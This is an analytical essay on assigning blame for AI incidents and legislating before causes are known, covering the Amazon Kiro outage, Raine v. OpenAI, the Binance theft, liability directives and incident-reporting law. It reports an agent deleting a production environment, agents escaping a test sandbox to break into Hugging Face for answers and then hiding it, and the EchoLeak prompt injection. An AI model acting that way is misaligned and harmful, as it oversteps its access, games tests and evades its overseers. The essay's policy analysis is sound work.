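There may also be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently examined 289 failed runs and, in up to about 60% of cases, disagreed about which step had caused the failure. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made AI look worse at attribution than it is, because they marked reasonable answers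 as wrong.

Who&When also covers only mistakes by agents. In the PocketOS case, its answer would have had to be something the agent did, because creating an overly powerful token was not a step in the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes "the wrong causal unit", and advises ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before blaming the agent. A few researchers have started to include other possible causes. *POIROT* (2026) describes a simulated medical team in which any combination of seven components, including hardware and a human, may be at fault, which gives 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible answers.

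### Amazon and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (the report is copied in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

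Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also said the disruption was small, affecting one service for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions. Amazon later made a similar argument about outages on its shopping site, saying that only one had involved AI tools and that the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI".

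The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, the coding agent, Kiro, normally needs approval from two people, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, and a human error had made those too broad. The outage therefore required both the excessive access and the agent's choice to delete the environment.

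Flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argued that Amazon's management had pushed staff to adopt its AI tool Kiro without adequate safeguards and then called the predictable result user error. Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI Caused Outage on Humans* replied that a person could have made the same error, but no person did. Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often a person and the AI would each make that error. If an engineer with too much access would delete the environment once in 10,000 tasks, and the agent once in 1,000, then nine of every ten deletions by the agent would not have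 happened with an engineer, and its involvement is not a coincidence. But correct access controls would have prevented all ten, so Amazon could still be right about the best fix.

Nobody outside Amazon can estimate the real rates. Amazon never published its internal report on the outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The unnamed insiders may have had their own reasons to blame a tool that managers were pressing on staff. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, calls the tool's actions central to the outages, but AI generated that summary from news coverage. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which helps under any of the three accounts.

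### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and offered to help him write a suicide note (Carrier Management (2025)).

OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. It cited its terms of use, which forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. It also said that he had been depressed and suicidal before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that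 ChatGPT helped plan*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's claim that this use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with its terms of use, because it must have foreseen the use to forbid it. Its lawyers may accept that conflict, since defendants routinely list every defence they might need, including ones that contradict each other. The point about his earlier depression is more serious because, if accurate, it makes it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But it would not absolve OpenAI if the chatbot made a vulnerable user's condition worse.

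The conversations are unusually good evidence because they record exactly what the chatbot told him. But OpenAI filed them under seal, so the public has seen only the parts each side chose to describe. Even the full transcripts can't show what he would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

After the family sued, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT, including parental controls and alerts to parents if a teenager may be in distress. Like Amazon, OpenAI could reduce the risk without accepting blame.

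### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People quickly linked the theft to AI. The next day, when Binance had not yet explained how the hackers got in, the commentator Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).

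In an explanation published on 3 November, Binance said hackers had spent months working their way into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's own internal AI tools (Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026)). The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the novelty was the victim's use of AI rather than the attacker's. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blamed employees for "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little human checking.

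The dispute is about which weakness mattered most, not whether the thieves were responsible, and most of the evidence comes from Binance. An exchange that has lost billions looks less careless if the attack was elaborate. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and cancelled the credentials of the engineers involved. This was sensible, but it means outside investigators can no longer examine the systems in use at the time unless Binance kept copies.

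The theft also shows why a better model may not be enough. A model that follows every instruction correctly can still do great damage if a thief is giving the instructions.

Each account of these three incidents supports a different rule:

| Incident | Suspected cause | Rule it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | The agent's choice | Human approval before an agent deletes anything important |
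| Kiro outage | Excessive access | Narrower permissions for engineers and their tools |
| Kiro outage | Pressure to use the tool | Safety reviews before a company sets targets for using AI |
| Raine | ChatGPT's responses | Safeguards for conversations about suicide |
| Raine | The user's misuse | Age checks and parental controls |
| Raine | Earlier depression | Better mental health care |
| Binance theft | Attackers' use of AI | Limits on access to models that are good at hacking |
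| Binance theft | Employees' careless use of AI | Compulsory review of AI-written code |
| Binance theft | The internal tool's access | Limits on what a company's AI tools can reach |

### Has the dispute blocked legislation?

California regulated companion chatbots while disputes over who was to blame continued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI and before the company had filed its answer. The act covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes ChatGPT. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

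Legislators didn't need to decide what had caused Adam Raine's death, because referring a suicidal teenager to a crisis service is worthwhile whether the danger comes from the chatbot, an earlier illness or both. They also already had a bill, which Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January 2025 after a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. This fits Boin and colleagues' suggestion that policy change is more likely after a crisis when a proposal already exists.

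The act was weaker than some campaigners wanted. Legislators removed a section that would have restricted features designed to encourage excessive use. On the day he signed the act, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using these products. That objection would have applied even if everyone had agreed that a chatbot caused a particular death.

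One act is limited evidence, because few politicians want to oppose a measure against teenage suicide. The incidents at PocketOS and Amazon don't appear to have led to any new law, but the damage was mostly commercial and the companies quickly changed their own practices, so legislators would have had little reason to act even if the cause had been clear.

### Would a larger warning change more?

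Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster, would persuade governments to control it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts this. He based his argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) on COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet by October 2022 governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research.

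Soares considered this the easier case, because few businesses depend on such research. AI companies have far more money at stake and could resist much harder. He argued that if governments couldn't act on the easier problem after such a severe warning, people should not expect them to act on AI.

Soares discussed two objections. One is that AI may require a different kind of government action from the kind that was missing in the pandemic. The other is that governments may respond better if people who favour sensible measures hold more senior advisory posts.

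In replies to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers thought campaigners hadn't tried hard enough. One asked whether a report and a meeting with the director of NIH might have stopped a research grant that Soares had criticised. Another knew of nobody working seriously on public support for pandemic preparedness. One group that had campaigned on the issue said that month that its operations were on hold. If so few people were pushing for reform, the lack of reform is weaker evidence of what governments would do under pressure.

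The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 also makes the pandemic a poor test of Soares's argument. If the virus came from an animal market, the pandemic wasn't a warning about laboratories, and the slow response is weak evidence of what governments do when the cause is clear. Soares could reply that even a reasonable chance of a laboratory accident should have been enough to make governments act. He could add that people will probably dispute the cause of an AI disaster too, as they did after much smaller incidents at Amazon and Binance.

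The American funding ban of July 2026 suggests that Soares was too pessimistic about whether governments would act, but it came more than six years after the outbreak began. A similar delay with AI could do much more harm if the technology keeps advancing quickly.

California's chatbot act shows that governments can respond to AI harms within months. But it mainly required companies to adopt protocols and issue reminders, which cost them little. Soares asked whether governments would stop dangerous research, and AI companies would have much more reason to fight that.

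## How can rules be made before the cause is settled?

A government can sensibly make a rule before anyone settles the cause of a disaster if the rule would be worthwhile under every plausible explanation. It can also change who has to prove what, or require companies to keep the records needed to settle the next dispute. Each method has a weakness, and a government that acts early will sometimes pay for a fix that prevents nothing.

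### How much should one disputed disaster matter?

People may learn less about future risk from a single disaster than the argument over its cause suggests. Suppose engineers in a small country expect one fatal coach crash from fading brakes every 100 years. They are unsure of that rate and give it only as much weight as 100 years of records containing one such crash (a gamma distribution with shape 1). Over the next 50 years there is one fatal crash, which fading brakes caused with probability *p*.

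The engineers now have the equivalent of 150 years of records. These contain two brake failures if the brakes caused the new crash and one if they didn't. If *p* is the probability that they did, the expected number of failures is 1 + *p*, and the expected rate is (1 + *p*)/150 a year. If each crash causes a loss of 1,000 units and better brakes would halve the risk, the yearly benefit is 500 times that rate.

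| Chance that the brakes caused the crash | Expected brake failures a year | Yearly benefit of better brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0067 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0.0133 | 6.7 |

If better brakes cost 2 units a year, they are worth buying even if the brakes had nothing to do with this crash, because brakes could still fail in future. If they cost 4, they are worth buying only if *p*, the probability that the brakes caused the crash, is above 20%. The dispute affects the decision only for fixes that cost between 3.3 and 6.7 units a year.

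Whether the brakes were at fault would matter even less if the engineers had more records to start from. With the equivalent of 1,000 years of records and ten brake failures, the yearly benefit would be 5.2 units if the brakes were at fault and 4.8 if they were not.

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander used similar reasoning to argue that the origin of COVID-19 doesn't matter very much. He imagined someone who, before the pandemic, thought the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic was equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, which gave an overall estimate of about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should raise her estimate to 27.5%, and proof that it didn't should lower it to 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%.

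His result depends on the numbers he chose. If the chance under the second theory were 1% instead of 10%, proof of a leak would raise the estimate to 32%, and proof that there was no leak would lower it to 14%. The answer would therefore change the estimate much more for someone who seriously doubted that leaks could cause pandemics.

Alexander accepts that an event can also expose a flaw in people's understanding of how such disasters happen. For example, the Lion Air crash alerted American pilots to MCAS, which no estimate of the overall crash rate could have done.

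The statistician William Briggs replied to Alexander in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist* that the origin matters a great deal, because people ought to know if scientists' experiments are killing people around the world. His argument is partly about accountability, which a calculation of future risk leaves out.

Alexander's own main counterargument is political. Hollywood insiders already knew that sexual abuse was common, he writes, but the allegations against Harvey Weinstein convinced people who wanted to act that others would join them. A disaster can bring together supporters of a safety rule in the same way, so a dispute over the disaster's cause can defeat a rule that was worth making beforehand.

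### Covering every plausible cause

Before the cause is settled, a government can adopt each fix whose chance of addressing the real cause is greater than its cost divided by its benefit. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that weak brakes alone caused a crash, a 30% chance that skipped inspections did and a 20% chance that poor training did. If each fix costs 2 units and is worth 10 when it addresses the real cause, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. The brake and inspection fixes are worth adopting, and the training fix breaks even.

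The weakness is that the public knowingly pays for at least one useless fix, and opponents of either fix may defeat the whole package.

A measure that works whatever the cause removes the need to pay for several fixes, but it usually protects against only one kind of harm. A backup stored elsewhere would have saved PocketOS's data whichever company was to blame for the deletion, but it would not help a company whose AI agent had published its customers' medical records. Legislators can therefore act without knowing the cause of the next AI incident, but they still have to guess what kind of harm it will do.

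Legislators can also make a broad rule harder to attack by giving each part its own justification. The US research policy of July 2026 is justified by the danger of the experiments, not by where COVID-19 came from. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit could dismiss arson as irrelevant to the chemical rule's emergency-planning provisions.

### Keeping investigation apart from blame

Witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from an investigator who can't punish them or make them pay damages. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can use much of the factual evidence behind those reports.

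But an investigator that cannot make rules depends on a regulator to act. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that the NTSB's chair said could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

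A government can also require machines to record evidence that investigators could use after the next accident. However, the people being recorded may object, as pilots do to cockpit cameras. Regulators also have to guess what data investigators will need. After the crash of United flight 585, for example, investigators had no data on the rudder.

### Paying victims without proving fault

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The coach passengers would not have to show that the engineers were careless, but they would still have to show that the brakes were defective and that the defect contributed to the crash. Strict liability therefore does not resolve the dispute over the cause.

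No-fault compensation largely avoids disputes over blame. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries through a public scheme since 1974, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensation. A passenger injured in a crash there would receive the same payment whether the driver, the depot or the brakes were to blame.

The drawback is that nobody has to find out what the cause was. A manufacturer also has less reason to improve its coaches if it pays the same contribution however many people they injure. A government could charge more to companies whose products do more harm, but having to decide which product caused each injury would reopen the dispute.

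### When a court can presume the cause

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to prove a cause but still requires proof. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products first put on sale or into use from that date.

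An injured person, called the claimant, still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume some of this in defined conditions:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
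| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the link or both |

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. To get the company's evidence, the claimant must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The directive's stated reason for helping claimants is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", as quoted by National Law Review.

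European courts had already moved in this direction, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group failed unusually often, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine had caused an injury from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

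The fifth condition in the table matters most when the cause is disputed, but the directive doesn't define how probable something must be to count as "likely". The word must mean less than full proof, or the presumption would add nothing.

A presumption can also make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. Suppose 100 families each lose 10 units in similar accidents, and a manufacturer's defect caused 40 of the accidents, but nobody can tell which 40. The manufacturer caused 400 units of harm. It pays nothing if courts require a probability above 50%, and 1,000 units if they presume the link at 40%. Courts could instead award each family 40% of its loss, for the correct total of 400, but the directive doesn't provide for that.

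### What the directive would change for AI

The directive deals well with companies that blame each other. Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, and the company that sold the agent under its own name blames the developer of the underlying model. The seller counts as a manufacturer, and the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the bill. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the seller's design or instructions caused the defect.

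A company also can't reduce what it owes because an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. It can still blame the injured person, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if that person was partly at fault.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it compensates people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes. It would apply to a European case like the Raines', since it covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. But the chatbot's developer could try to rebut a presumed causal link by pointing to an earlier illness, as OpenAI did in California.

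A claimant may win through a presumption without anyone learning what went wrong. If a developer loses because the evidence was too complicated for the claimant to understand, its engineers won't learn from the judgment what to repair.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered claims of carelessness, including those against deployers and those brought by businesses. If a claimant showed that a company had failed in a duty of care, and that this failure had probably influenced an AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the failure caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The directive might therefore have helped a business show that poor safeguards led an agent to delete its data, but it would not have helped the Raines show that ChatGPT's answers led to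 their son's death.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

### Reporting an incident before the cause is clear

A law on reporting AI incidents has to require less certainty about the cause than a court does, because reports are partly meant to help find it. The EU AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

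Article 73 of the act applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or hiring. The company that provides the system must report an incident once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) says the malfunction must be "causal, or likely to be causal" for the harm.

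Under the draft guidance, an indirect link between a system and harm is enough to require a report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis that does harm only after a clinical decision. The provider would have to report it and could not avoid this by blaming the doctor. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system, during its own investigation, in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That would preserve the kind of evidence that investigators may have lost when Binance rebuilt its systems.

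These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems shortly before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety rules already cover. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates.

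Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents without undue delay, as Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, when the parts of the act that the EU had not postponed took effect, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes.

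But the definition of a serious incident fits such models poorly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, legislators wrote it for complete AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The institute thinks serious harm to property or the environment is the only harm in the definition that could plausibly cover this.

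Companies have a reason to read such definitions narrowly, because recording a harm can help someone sue over it, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. To reassure companies, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI signed the code, and by September 2026 it had reported an incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the act required the report. One example can't show that the reassurance worked, especially as journalists were already asking about OpenAI's agents.

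Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make reporting depend even more on facts that may be unknown. They require AI developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which apply only if harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

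The lawyers Arnold and Llerena argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach might not qualify for mandatory reporting. In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The nonprofit METR later reported that they had, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The legal duty to report could therefore depend on a fact that only an investigation revealed.

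The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would partly solve this problem. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. But Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define and prove. They would also require reports of unexpected events that could change officials' understanding of the risks.

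### Who would investigate an AI incident?

After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders had to rely mainly on Hugging Face and OpenAI for basic facts. A week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither company had given its exact date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI said it was working with external advisers and would publish a technical report. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation.

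In a September article that Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena proposed a permanent federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. The investigator could examine the AI systems involved, bring in outside experts such as METR, and compel companies to provide documents and testimony. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after clearly defined events and keep some information confidential. Arnold and Llerena said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had OpenAI's consent.

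Other proposals are more modest. Fox-Sowell reports that the Aspen Institute has drafted a framework for US states to investigate AI incidents much as governments investigate air accidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database so that companies can look for a root cause shared by several incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

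Like the NTSB, a federal AI investigator would be unable to order a fix, and it would face far more incidents. Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. No agency could investigate every AI failure, down to each agent that deletes the wrong file. But an agency that investigated only the worst cases would miss the minor failures that might warn of them.

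The agency would also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. That keeps the study manageable, but an investigator may not know at first whether an AI agent made a mistake or followed a hacker's instructions.

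### What an AI investigator needs to see

Someone investigating an AI incident would need more than a record of what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that could help distinguish between causes. The table simplifies that list.

| Record | What it could help settle |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the standing instructions | Whether the agent ignored a good instruction or followed a bad one |
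| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Whether an outsider planted instructions |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whether it overlooked or misread something |
| Model version, settings and recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and how to repeat the run |
| Tools, permissions and credentials | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers discovered in 2025, illustrates the difficulty of making rules before the cause is settled. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public reports don't give enough detail to tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first explanation would call for separating users' requests more clearly from other text, and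 the second for training the model to refuse.

Ezell and colleagues note that, even in a full log, an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. Logs also contain private information, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief could steal.

When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A 30-day log could easily miss the start of an attack that lasted months, like the one on Binance. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. This is a reasonable compromise, but it might not have extended the logs in the PocketOS case, where the agent was doing a routine task when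 it found the key to the live database.

### What does it cost to fix the wrong thing?

If a fix is easy to drop later, adopting it by mistake can cost less than delaying it by mistake. Suppose better brakes cost 4 units a year and there is a 50% chance that weak brakes caused the one crash in the earlier example. If they didn't, better brakes are worth 3.3 units a year, so the country loses 0.7 units a year by requiring them. If they did, better brakes are worth 6.7 units a year, so the country loses 2.7 units a year by going without them. If a report settles the question after five years, requiring the brakes by mistake will have cost about 3 units, while delaying them by mistake will have cost about 13.

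Unrecoverable costs make waiting more attractive. Suppose manufacturers must also spend 10 units on new equipment before they can make the better brakes. Acting at once gains an average of 1 unit a year, or 5 units before the report arrives, but has a 50% chance of wasting the 10 units, an expected loss of 5. The expected gain and loss are equal, so the country should wait if the equipment costs any more than that. This is one reason to require logs sooner than a research ban or an aircraft redesign, since a company can stop keeping logs.

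The calculation leaves out any new danger that a fix creates, and a harmful fix is much worse than an ineffective one. After the September 11 attacks, governments required strong, lockable cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The Germanwings co-pilot later used such a door to lock his captain out and crash the plane. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they caused.

People can also learn too much from one failure and then too much from the next. Alexander describes this happening with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in 2022, critics said the movement should challenge deceptive chief executives early and value strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. Critics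 then said the movement should not accuse a chief executive without firm proof, and that strong boards were dangerous.

A legislature can limit the harm from a mistaken rule by setting a date to review it once the final report is out. But the review also gives opponents another chance to weaken a good rule, probably when few other people are paying attention.
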